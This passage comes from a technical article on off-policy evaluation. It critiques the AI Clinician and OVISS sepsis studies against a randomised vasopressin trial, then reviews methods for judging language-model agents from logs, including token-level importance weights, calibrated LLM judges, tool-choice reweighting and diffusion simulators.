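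In that test, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Patients whose doses happened to match the AI Clinician's suggestions had the lowest mortality. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the learned policy's value was reliably higher than the doctors'.

Converting these values back into death rates makes the result look less plausible. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. The doctors' value of 56.9 fits that rate if the average episode lasted about 17 steps, since (1 − 2 × 0.164) × 100 × 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 57. With episodes of that length, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 84. Taken literally, the estimate means the AI Clinician would have prevented almost every death. More likely, the weights favoured unusual records, such as short stays that ended well.

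The weights are one reason to expect this. The AI Clinician recommends a single action in each state, so a patient whose doctors departed from it even once would get a weight of zero. To avoid zero weights, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time. If the other 1% is spread evenly over the remaining 24 actions, each of them is about 2,400 times less likely than the recommended one. A patient whose doctors departed from the recommendations once therefore still gets almost no weight compared with a patient whose doctors always followed them.

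The result also depended on how the doctors' policy was modelled. When it was estimated from 500 different groupings of the patients, the AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound for only 66.4% of the groupings. The records also date laboratory results by when the sample was taken, so the AI Clinician sometimes had results that the doctors were still waiting for.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

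A few months earlier, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had warned about such estimates in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of them also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper. The team built a very similar model from the same database, with 750 states and 25 actions, and counted how many of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight.

| Candidate policy | Patients with a non-zero weight | Their average stay, in four-hour steps |
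|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |
| The doctors' most common action in each state | 167 | 6 |
| (All test patients) | 3,855 | 13 |

At the group's death rate of 21%, even a simple average over 25 patients would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. These patients were also unrepresentative, with stays less than a third as long as the average. The second row suggests that the problem is hard to avoid with any policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because even the policy closest to normal practice matched only 4% of the patients.

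Different estimators led to different conclusions. Ordinary importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A learned model gave values so high that they implied no deaths. A weighted doubly robust estimator, which relies partly on that model, gave the learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy. Self-normalised per-decision importance sampling, which does not use the model, showed no clear advantage for the learned policy. Its highest estimate was for a policy of never giving either treatment.

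An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis and 400 have severe sepsis. Doctors give drugs to half of the mild patients and all of the severe ones. Among mild patients, 5% die with or without the drugs. Among severe patients, 40% die with the drugs and 80% would die without them. Under a policy of never giving the drugs, 35% of all patients would die, compared with 19% under the doctors' policy. But the only records that match the "never treat" policy are those of 300 mild patients, so the self-normalised estimate of its death rate is 5%. The average weight is 0.6 instead of 1, which is the same warning sign as in the pump-alarm example.

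Learning algorithms can exploit the same gap. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended an approach that doctors had hardly ever tried on such patients.

The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and changed only the random starting point of the clustering, the new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, the match fell to 14%. An evaluator who judges one of these policies learns little about the others, although the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

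Gottesman and colleagues also examined the other evidence in the AI Clinician paper, that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation. The plot of mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended dose is a U with its lowest point at zero. They drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced a U, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so patients whose doses were far from the recommendation were usually on high doses. Patients on high doses tend to be sicker and die more often.

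### The argument over doing nothing

In the AI Clinician paper, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that the evaluation was faulty. They argued that importance sampling counts the deaths of very sick patients against the doctors but ignores them for a policy that would have treated those patients differently, so a policy can score well just by disagreeing with the doctors in difficult cases.

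Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version, which made decisions every hour, on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while their version recommended no treatment. They attributed this partly to the reward, which depends only on survival, not on restoring blood pressure. They also objected to the original's four-hour steps. A patient's pressure can collapse and recover within that time, so the record may show a vasopressor given to someone with normal average pressure.

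The original authors, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs was misleading, because it used only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. It recommended vasopressors more often than the doctors gave them, so it could not have been scoring well by leaving patients untreated. They defended survival as the reward, citing trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but worsened survival.

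The reply from Komorowski and colleagues is persuasive about the single patient. Jeter and colleagues used different patients, different time steps and a different model, so their example shows little about the original policy. Komorowski and colleagues added that the doctors had tolerated the same low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests that something relevant went unrecorded.

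Their defence of the estimate is weaker. The estimate depends on which patients had matching treatment, and average doses do not show this. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressors and still get most of its weight from patients who recovered quickly. They also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the treatment choices in the records matched the recommendation. But an action that doctors chose 5% of the time has a weight of about 20, and the weights of five such actions in a row multiply to about 3 million. As further support, Komorowski and colleagues ran their model with the doctors' policy, and it predicted a death rate of 22.47% when the actual rate was 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces ordinary care, for which the data are plentiful, but it does not test the model's predictions for the AI Clinician's choices.

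Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag tested off-policy evaluation on records generated by a simple simulator of sepsis patients. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. The off-policy estimate of the learned policy's performance was optimistic, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

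### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with a vasopressor called norepinephrine, and may add a second one, vasopressin. In a later, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for when to add vasopressin, with one yes-or-no decision per hour for up to 120 hours. The reward combines survival with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation.

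They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from elsewhere.

| Outside records | Hospitals | Patients | Doctors started vasopressin | Rule would start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 1 | 3,056 | 49% | 87% |
| Across the United States (eICU) | 208 | 910 | 20% | 89% |
| Pittsburgh health system | 18 | 6,251 | 24% | 87% |

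Using self-normalised importance sampling, one of their two methods, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule had an advantage of 31 reward points over the doctors (95% interval 15 to 52). For the 628 Californian patients alone, the estimated advantage was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). These points combine several outcomes, so they cannot be converted into lives saved.

The second method compared hours when the doctors' action agreed with the rule to hours when it did not. It weighted patients by the inverse probability of their treatment to adjust for recorded differences between them. Agreement was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

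The rule departs far from normal practice, something Gottesman and colleagues had advised against. It recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients whose doctors also gave it, but only 338 of them received it in the recommended hour. The result was also sensitive to the study's design.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Pittsburgh, adjusted for hospital and unit | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
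| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Agreement with an arbitrary rule: start after two hours | 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30) |

With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. The last row of the table supports the study, because agreement with an arbitrary rule did not look good, whereas even absurd policies looked good in the plots by Gottesman and colleagues. Another check, on whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, is much less informative. Unrecorded differences in illness that influenced doctors' care would also affect how many patients died, but not whether they died in an odd-numbered hour.

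To measure how much hidden confounding could explain the result, Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46. This is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded cause would need, with both agreement and death, to account for the whole association. For a risk ratio R above 1, the formula is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Death was common in these patients, and the reported figure matches the usual approximation for common outcomes, which sets R to the square root of the inverse of the odds ratio. Here R = √(1/0.81) ≈ 1.11, which gives 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27. An unrecorded cause of that strength would be enough to make the result compatible with no benefit. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

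Kalimouttou and colleagues write that bedside use requires randomised trials. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. It therefore treats the larger benefit in OVISS as a reason for caution. Rimawi (2025) argues in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* that patients who start vasopressin at high norepinephrine doses die more often because they are already sicker, not because of the timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Even so, the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine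 and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* cites OVISS in support of starting vasopressin earlier, though it calls the best timing uncertain.

### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

In October 2026, a randomised trial called VASSPR provided a partial check. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, it compared two fixed thresholds for adding vasopressin, which were doses of other vasopressors of 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. It did not test the OVISS rule, which weighs several measurements for each patient. Hospitals recommended one threshold or the other, and doctors could depart from the recommendation. Because the trial assigned strategies to hospitals at random, the severity of a patient's illness could not determine which strategy applied.

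HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports the results for 3,959 patients. The trial's percentages are for the patients whose care was most likely to differ between the two strategies.

| | OVISS: doctors | OVISS: rule | Trial: later start | Trial: earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% | 42.7% | 68.0% |
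| Median dose of other vasopressors at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Within 28 days, 31.8% of patients died under the earlier strategy and 33.0% under the later one, an odds ratio of about 0.95. If the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 had applied in full, about 28.5% of patients would have died under the earlier strategy.

The difference in doses was at least as large as in OVISS, so the trial is evidence against the idea that starting vasopressin earlier saves many lives. It is weaker evidence against the rule. If we treat the patients as two equal and independent groups, the trial's odds ratio has a rough 95% range of 0.83 to 1.08, and the real range is probably wider because hospitals were randomized instead of patients. The trial also raised the share of patients on vasopressin by only 25 percentage points, while the rule would raise it by 56. If the benefit shrank in proportion, the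 odds ratio of 0.81 would become about 0.91, which the trial could not distinguish from no effect. The rule might also help by choosing the right patients, which a fixed threshold cannot test.

The two studies also differ on kidney failure. In OVISS, agreement with the rule was associated with about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (an odds ratio of 0.47). In the trial, patients under both strategies had a median of 29 days without it. A median can miss a difference when most patients never need the therapy, but an effect as large as the one in OVISS should appear in the trial's more detailed results.

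### What doctors can add to the records

Doctors can improve an estimate before anyone runs a trial, for example by reading the records that determine it. In a self-normalised estimate V̂, removing patient i changes the result by

wᵢ × (V̂ − Rᵢ) / (total weight − wᵢ)

Suppose 25 patients with equal weights match the candidate policy and two of them died, so the estimated death rate is 8%. Removing one of the patients who died would lower the estimate to 4.2%. The evaluator can rank all the patients by how much removing each one changes the estimate, then give the top few charts to a doctor. For fitted Q evaluation, the evaluator can measure the change by refitting the model without a record.

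The doctor may find a recording error, a patient who was dying of something else, or a treatment choice that makes sense only given a fact missing from the database. Komorowski and colleagues in effect did this for the patient in the critics' example, and suspected that the patient should have been excluded from the data. But the reviewer should decide which records to exclude without knowing whether each one raises or lowers the estimate, so that the exclusions can't be chosen to produce a preferred result. Reviewing existing charts also cannot show what would have happened under the candidate policy to patients whose treatment never matched it.

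For those patients, an evaluator can ask experts to judge what would have happened under the option doctors never chose. In the invented example, doctors treated all 400 severe cases, so the records contain no outcomes for untreated severe cases. Suppose experts estimate from the charts that 80% of these patients would have died without treatment. The estimated death rate for never treating anyone then rises from 5% to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 80% = 35%, which is the true rate.

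Each judgement about an imagined outcome must share the weight of the patient it describes, so that the mix of patients stays the same. If the evaluator added the 400 imagined outcomes to the log as extra patients, there would be 800 severe cases and 600 mild ones, and the reweighted estimate would be 48% instead of 35%.

Errors in the experts' judgements change the estimate in proportion. If the experts said 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 27%, 8 points too low. Their opinions may also reflect the same habits that made doctors treat every severe case, so agreement among them is not independent evidence. The task is even harder with many decisions, because the experts would have to predict how a patient would fare if an unfamiliar policy also made every later decision.

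*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimates the value of an AI system's sepsis recommendations from held-out patient records, and separately examines what critical care physicians decide when they receive such advice. Experts rated the options on a grid of possible treatments, and the study treats the highest-rated option as optimal. It compares how often physicians chose that option with how often they would have chosen it by always following the AI's advice. An estimate from records usually assumes that the policy's choices are carried out, but in a hospital the physician decides, so the policy applied to patients combines the AI's recommendations with the physician's judgment.

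## Can language-model agents be evaluated from logs?

The AI Clinician chose among 25 treatments, but a language-model agent can write any text, and its situation includes everything it has read and written so far. A log therefore rarely contains the same situation or the same long reply twice. How much an evaluator can still learn from the log depends on the kind of task.

| Task | Example in the plant | What an evaluator can do without a live trial |
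|---|---|---|
| Write one response | Advise an operator about an alarm | Let the candidate answer the logged questions, then score its answers |
| Choose among a few tools | Look up the valve's history, run a calculation or call an engineer | Reweight the logged choices, if they were partly random |
| Complete a long task | Trace a fault through 30 commands | Simulate how the plant would respond to each command |

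### What changes when the action is text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, so the probability of a whole response is a product with one factor per token. The importance weight of a response y to a prompt x is therefore a product too:

w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x) = Π π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / μ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

A single response thus has the same problem as a task with hundreds of decisions. Suppose the candidate's probability for each logged token is 10% higher or 10% lower than the logging model's, equally often. The mean squared weight is then 1.01 per token, or 1.04 if the difference is 20%.

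| Tokens | Effective sample size of 100,000 responses, 10% difference | The same, 20% difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60,800 | 14,100 |
| 200 | 13,700 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | Practically zero |

An agent that writes 50 tokens in each of 20 turns reaches the last row in one episode.

The evaluator also needs the probabilities. If nobody recorded them, the usual method is teacher forcing, which means feeding a finished response back into a model and reading off the probability of each token. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this for their chat models, and that only one service was found to do it reliably among those hosting open-weight models. A more basic problem is that many teams run their agents at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. The logging policy then never randomises, so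 overlap fails for any candidate that would write something else.

Even the action itself can be unclear. Liu and colleagues describe an episode from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in which the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." with a full stop at the end. The agent was already at the bin, so that command was unavailable. The software running the agent instead sent the permitted command with the most words in common, "go to cabinet 1". The propensity of the executed command is the total probability of all the texts that the software would have turned into it, and nobody can list them all.

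### A test of reweighting on single responses

Landesberg and Narayan tested how well they could rank language models from logs when each model writes one response. They took 4,961 opening questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and collected answers to each from five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The others were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing answers.

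GPT-5 scored every answer, and its scores served as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, also scored every answer and acted as the judge. The estimators could use all of the judge's scores but, in most runs, only a fraction of GPT-5's. Each estimator was run 1,250 times, with different sample sizes, fractions of GPT-5's scores and random seeds.

| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Best policy identified |
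|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 38% | 9% |
| Importance sampling with stabilised weights | 47% | 19% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% | 46% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights, adjusted for length | 94% | 88% |
| Fresh responses, raw judge scores | 91% | 80% |
| Fresh responses, calibrated scores, adjusted for length | 94% | 90% |

Guessing would put half the pairs in the right order. The deliberately bad policy appears in four of the ten pairs, so a method that could identify only that policy and guessed the rest would get 70% right. Importance sampling did much worse than 70%. The doubly robust methods did better because they also used fresh responses from the candidate. Combining those responses with logged data was no more accurate than using fresh responses alone, although Landesberg and Narayan had expected the combination to be the most accurate.

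They had also expected stabilised weights, which depend only on the judge's score and vary much less than the raw weights, to make importance sampling work. The effective sample size rose sharply, but the rankings stayed close to chance.

| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised | Target coverage | Reported penalty on the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
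| Clone | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9 times |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 60.5 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 23.8 times |
| Deliberately bad | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 37.6 times |

The high figures in the third column are not reassuring, because they mean that the stabilised weights are nearly equal. The estimate for each candidate therefore stays close to the plain average of the log, which is the logging policy's value. If the effective sample size is a share e of the log, reweighting can move the average by at most √(1/e − 1) standard deviations of the scores, which is 0.23 standard deviations when e is 95%.

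The same calculation also explains why the stabilised estimates had a typical error of only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as small as the error with calibrated fresh responses. That figure excludes the deliberately bad policy, and the other candidates were probably about as good as the logging policy. If so, an estimator that always returned the log's average would look accurate but be useless for choosing between them.

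### Target coverage and its bound

To explain the failure, Landesberg and Narayan propose a measure called target-typicality coverage, or target coverage for short. It asks how many logged responses look like something the candidate would write:

1. For each response, compute the average surprisal per token under the candidate, which is the average of −log π(yᵢ | …). Text that the candidate is likely to write has low surprisal.
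2. Find the level that 90% of the candidate's own responses stay below.
3. Count the share of logged responses below that level.

If the candidate and the logging policy were identical, the share would be 90%. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged responses only if the share is at least 70%, and only the clone met this threshold in their test.

They connect the measure to a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate that reweights outcomes:

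standard error ≥ σ × α/√(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

Here α is the share of the candidate's responses in the typical region (0.9 by construction), β is the share of logged responses in that region, and n is the number of logged responses. The χ² term measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within the region, and σ is the smallest noise in the score of any typical response once the prompt and response are fixed.

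The formula shows that coverage is only part of the explanation. At 19% coverage, α/√β is 2.1, compared with 0.95 for identical policies. An evaluator would need nearly five times as much data to compensate, which is a manageable increase. If the reported penalties of 24 to 61 combine this term with the χ² term, they must come mostly from the χ² term. Of the three candidates that failed, the one with different instructions had the best coverage but also the largest penalty, so coverage above 70% does not guarantee stable weights.

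If a judge always gives the same response the same score, σ and the lower bound are both 0, even though the estimate would still vary with which responses were logged.

Faulty likelihoods make the results harder to interpret. The clone is the same model as the logging policy, so all its weights should have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%. Instead, its effective sample size was 26%, and its target coverage was 80% instead of 90%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to differences between generating text and scoring it later through a commercial service, including rounding errors that add up over many tokens, but say they cannot separate this problem from poor coverage. Their test is good evidence that reweighting fails with the likelihoods an ordinary customer can get. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory that stores exact token probabilities as its model generates text, although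 long responses from clearly different models would still have extremely uneven weights.

### Scoring fresh responses

The more successful approach drops the logged responses and keeps the logged prompts. The candidate answers each prompt, the cheap judge scores the answers, and a correction brings the judge's scores into line with the reference. Landesberg and Narayan fit that correction on the answers that have both scores. They require the corrected score never to fall as the judge's score rises, and in the best version they also take the length of the answer into account, because judges tend to favour long answers. The final estimate is

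average corrected score over all answers + average remaining error over the answers with a reference score

This has the same form as a doubly robust estimate, but it needs no importance weights for the candidate's text.

Most of the gain in ranking came from the fresh responses, since the judge's raw scores already put 91% of pairs in the right order. Calibration improved the uncertainty estimates more than the ranking. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, while calibrated bootstrap intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Using all the prompts, with reference scores for only 5% of them, the calibrated method ordered 99% of pairs correctly. Scoring cost about $4, compared with $55 to score everything with GPT-5.

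The correction can fail for a new candidate. For the deliberately bad policy, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting 50 to 200 reference scores for each candidate and testing whether the average error is zero. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini judged its own answers, and the corrected scores were too high by 0.065. The reference scores in the main test came from a language model, GPT-5, so the 94% measures agreement with that model, not with the people who asked the questions.

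Getting fresh responses requires running the candidate, which is harmless if its output is text that nobody has to act on. A language model could write advice for 1,000 recorded plant alarms, and the engineers could score the advice without following it. But they would only be judging how good the advice looks, and wouldn't learn whether the pressure would have fallen. If the output is a command that cuts the feed, carrying it out is the live trial that the plant's owners wanted to avoid.

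Conversations have a milder form of the same problem. The candidate can write a new reply to the first message, but the person wrote the second message in the log in response to the old reply. From then on, the evaluator needs real people or a simulation of them.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Reweighting text is feasible when the candidate differs from the logging model in a limited and known way. In one common example, the log contains single responses from a model, and the candidate is the same model with best-of-N selection added. The candidate draws N responses and sends the one that a scoring program rates highest.

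Let u be the share of the model's possible responses to a prompt that score lower than the logged one. For that response to be chosen, the other N − 1 drafts must all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and the response could be any of the N drafts. Ignoring ties, its weight is

w = N × u^(N−1)

The weight never exceeds N, however long the response is. The evaluator doesn't need token probabilities, because drawing and scoring extra responses from the model gives an estimate of u. The mean squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), so 1,000 logged responses have the following effective sample sizes.

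| Drafts per response | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 438 |
| 16 | 16 | 121 |
| 64 | 64 | 31 |

The log records what people did after they received a response, which fresh responses can't show. An evaluator could use this record to check whether the responses that the scoring program rates higher also lead to fewer complaints.

The advantage shrinks in long conversations. If the system chose among four drafts at each of ten turns, the mean squared weight would be (16/7)¹⁰, or about 3,900, so 100,000 logged conversations would have an effective sample size of about 26.

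### Choosing among a few tools

Another way to get enough overlap is to evaluate a smaller decision. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies agents that make a single choice among complete tool calls, such as reading one document or closing a ticket. The eleven tools run on simulated business services. In the standard version, the logging policy chooses the cheapest permitted call 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random among all permitted options, including doing nothing. The log records the exact probabilities.

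These conditions suit importance sampling. With five permitted options, each of the less common ones has a propensity of 0.06, so the largest weight is about 17. There is only one decision, so weights are not multiplied across steps. If the logging policy explored only 5% of the time, the largest weight would be 100.

No estimator was best in every setting. In one, a model that predicted returns directly had an average error of 0.014, compared with 0.027 for a doubly robust estimator, on a scale where a success without costs counts as 1. In an environment with more outdated information and more service failures, the direct model's error rose to 0.095, while the doubly robust estimator's was 0.023. Li also trained tool selectors on 1,930 tasks from the public Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Selectors based on the two approaches had balanced accuracies of 82% and 80% on functions not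 in their training data.

Li reports a candidate's value as "not identified" if the candidate would use a tool that never appears in the log. Two such candidates may still be comparable, because the effect of a missing action cancels out of the difference between their values if both would take it in the same situations. In the earlier example, pump alarms are a tenth of all alarms, and the log has no interventions in them. Suppose two new agents would both intervene in pump alarms, with an unknown success rate x. In the other alarms, one agent always intervenes and succeeds 90% of the time, while the other always holds and succeeds 77.5% of the time.

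| Agent | Value | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Always intervenes | 0.81 + 0.1x | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Intervenes only in pump alarms | 0.70 + 0.1x | 0.70 to 0.80 |

The first agent is better by about 0.11 for every possible x, but the owners can't tell from this whether either agent is better than the present controller, which holds in pump alarms. For that comparison, Li proposes changing the candidate so that it copies the existing policy wherever the log lacks the candidate's preferred action. The difference between the changed candidate and the existing policy is then identifiable. It was identifiable in all five of Li's runs with missing tools, but the confidence bounds were too wide to show that the changed candidate was an improvement.

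*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) describes a pilot with real people that had far less data and no recorded propensities. Ozolcer and Bae logged 23 sessions in which seven students talked with a health coach built on a language model. The students rated 280 of the coach's 350 replies. Ozolcer and Bae left the language model unchanged and evaluated only two choices per turn: which tool to use (web search, code, email or none) and whether to answer concisely or in detail.

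| Policy | Tool results and engagement | Satisfaction | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Follow simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Follow rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool had the highest total, though the intervals overlap. On both separate measures, it scored worse than never using one. The total gives tool results a weight of 0.5 for users with high health literacy, whom tools seemed to help most, and 0.2 for the others. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of weights, which cannot be determined from the log.

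Ozolcer and Bae highlight users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, for whom always using a tool had an estimated effect of −0.3 on tool results and engagement and −1.4 on satisfaction. Checking subgroups for harm is sensible, but the study had only seven people in four subgroups, an average of fewer than two each.

The weights are also doubtful, because the estimated probabilities of using each tool had an average calibration error of 0.16. If the true probability of a search is 0.30 and the estimate is 0.46, the weight is 2.2 instead of 3.3. Nobody ran any of the four policies to check the estimates, so Ozolcer and Bae go beyond the evidence when they conclude that the method is stable enough to guide changes to the coach without new trials.

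They also treat each turn as a separate decision. They estimate what would happen if the coach changed its choice in one turn of a conversation that had developed under the old policy, not what would happen over a whole conversation. The students' conversations changed over time, with tool use peaking at 70% of replies and falling to 26% after the fifteenth turn, and ratings also declined. If the coach had used a tool in every turn, the conversations would have developed differently, and the log does not contain those conversations.

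### Simulating a long task

For tasks in which every action changes what follows, Liu and colleagues use a diffusion simulator that takes turns with the candidate:

1. An encoder turns the current observation, such as a web page, into a list of 64 numbers.
2. An adapter translates the list into a form that the candidate's language model can take as input.
3. The candidate writes an action.
4. The diffusion network starts from random noise and, in 50 steps, turns it into the list for the next observation.
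5. Other parts of the network predict the reward and whether the episode has ended.

The evaluator averages the results of 32 or more simulated episodes. Because the network generates the whole observation at once, an early mistake cannot spread from token to token within a page, though errors can still build up across pages. The evaluator can reuse the simulator for new candidates, but each new language model needs its own adapter.

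Liu and colleagues adjust step 4 in two ways. The first makes the new observation fit the action that the candidate just took. The second favours observations after which the candidate would be likely to take the actions that follow in the simulation. A real environment has no equivalent of the second adjustment, since it responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it. This adjustment arises because Liu and colleagues leave the unknown logging probabilities out of the importance weight. If the weight included them, the later actions would have an average weight of exactly 1 after every observation, and the adjustment would disappear. Still, it helped on WebShop, the shopping environment, where removing it lowered the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30.

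The tests covered WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and HotpotQA (answering questions by searching for information). Each log contained only 256 to 744 episodes, and few succeeded. The smallest ALFWorld log had about nine successes.

In most tests, the candidates were five versions of one agent, which took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. Liu and colleagues ran each version in the real environment for 64 to 128 episodes to find its true value. For the versions with 50% random actions, the largest trajectory weight was 10¹⁶ to 10³⁰ times the smallest, depending on the environment. One doubly robust estimate was about 6 × 10²⁰ for a task with rewards between 0 and 1.

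The table gives the rank correlations with the true values. The last column is for a rule that ranks the versions by how rarely they act at random, without using the log. Its correlations can be calculated from the true values that Liu and colleagues published.

| Test | Diffusion simulator (95% interval) | Self-normalised importance sampling | Fewer random actions is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.00) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
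| ScienceWorld | 0.82 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.67 (−0.91 to 1.00) | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.80 (0.11 to 1.00) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.00) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA, two agents together | 0.81 (0.23 to 1.00) | 0.13 | – |

The simulator averaged 0.82 over the six tests. Self-normalised importance sampling was the best of the five older methods, averaging 0.48, but Liu and colleagues attribute its good results to rounding errors that happened to produce the right order. Fitted Q evaluation averaged 0.10.

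With five points per test, the intervals are so wide that several correlations could be close to zero. The last column is a bigger concern. In the five tests with a single agent, the rule averages 0.93 and the simulator 0.82. An evaluator that measured only how randomly an agent behaves would therefore pass these tests, even if it could not tell a good agent from a bad one. The sixth test is more informative because it includes two differently trained agents, but it also consists mostly of versions with random actions mixed in.

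The older methods were also unlikely to do well in this comparison. The logged agents ran at temperature 0, so the token likelihoods used to compute the importance weights were not the agents' real propensities. The version of fitted Q evaluation assumed that the candidate would always take the action with the highest estimated value, because the candidate's action probabilities were unavailable. The comparison shows that these methods fail on such logs, but not how well they would work on logs with randomised actions and recorded propensities.

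The estimated values were far too high. For the second ALFWorld agent, the simulator's estimates ranged from 0.77 to 0.79, while the true values ranged from 0 to 0.25. The version that acted entirely at random had an estimate of 0.78 but succeeded in none of its 72 real episodes. The estimates were probably too high partly because the training procedure repeats successful episodes five times to make up for their rarity. Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to rank agents, and suggest using it to choose which ones to test in a small number of live trials.

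Even the rankings depended on chance. Liu and colleagues averaged the estimates over five random seeds before computing the correlations in the table. With single seeds, the correlation for the second ALFWorld agent ranged from −0.50 to 1.00. When they described each WebShop page with 32 numbers instead of 64, the ranking reversed completely, to a correlation of −1.00. They also found no consistent relationship between the simulators' errors on held-out data and the accuracy of the resulting estimates, so a team with only a log could not have used those errors to tell whether a simulator ranked agents correctly or backwards.

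## How should a system log its decisions so that later agents can be evaluated?

Some of the logs in the previous section came from agents that never chose at random, and others had token probabilities that nobody could recover reliably. A team that still controls the logging system can avoid both problems by randomizing some decisions and recording the probabilities.

### Why recorded randomisation removes confounding

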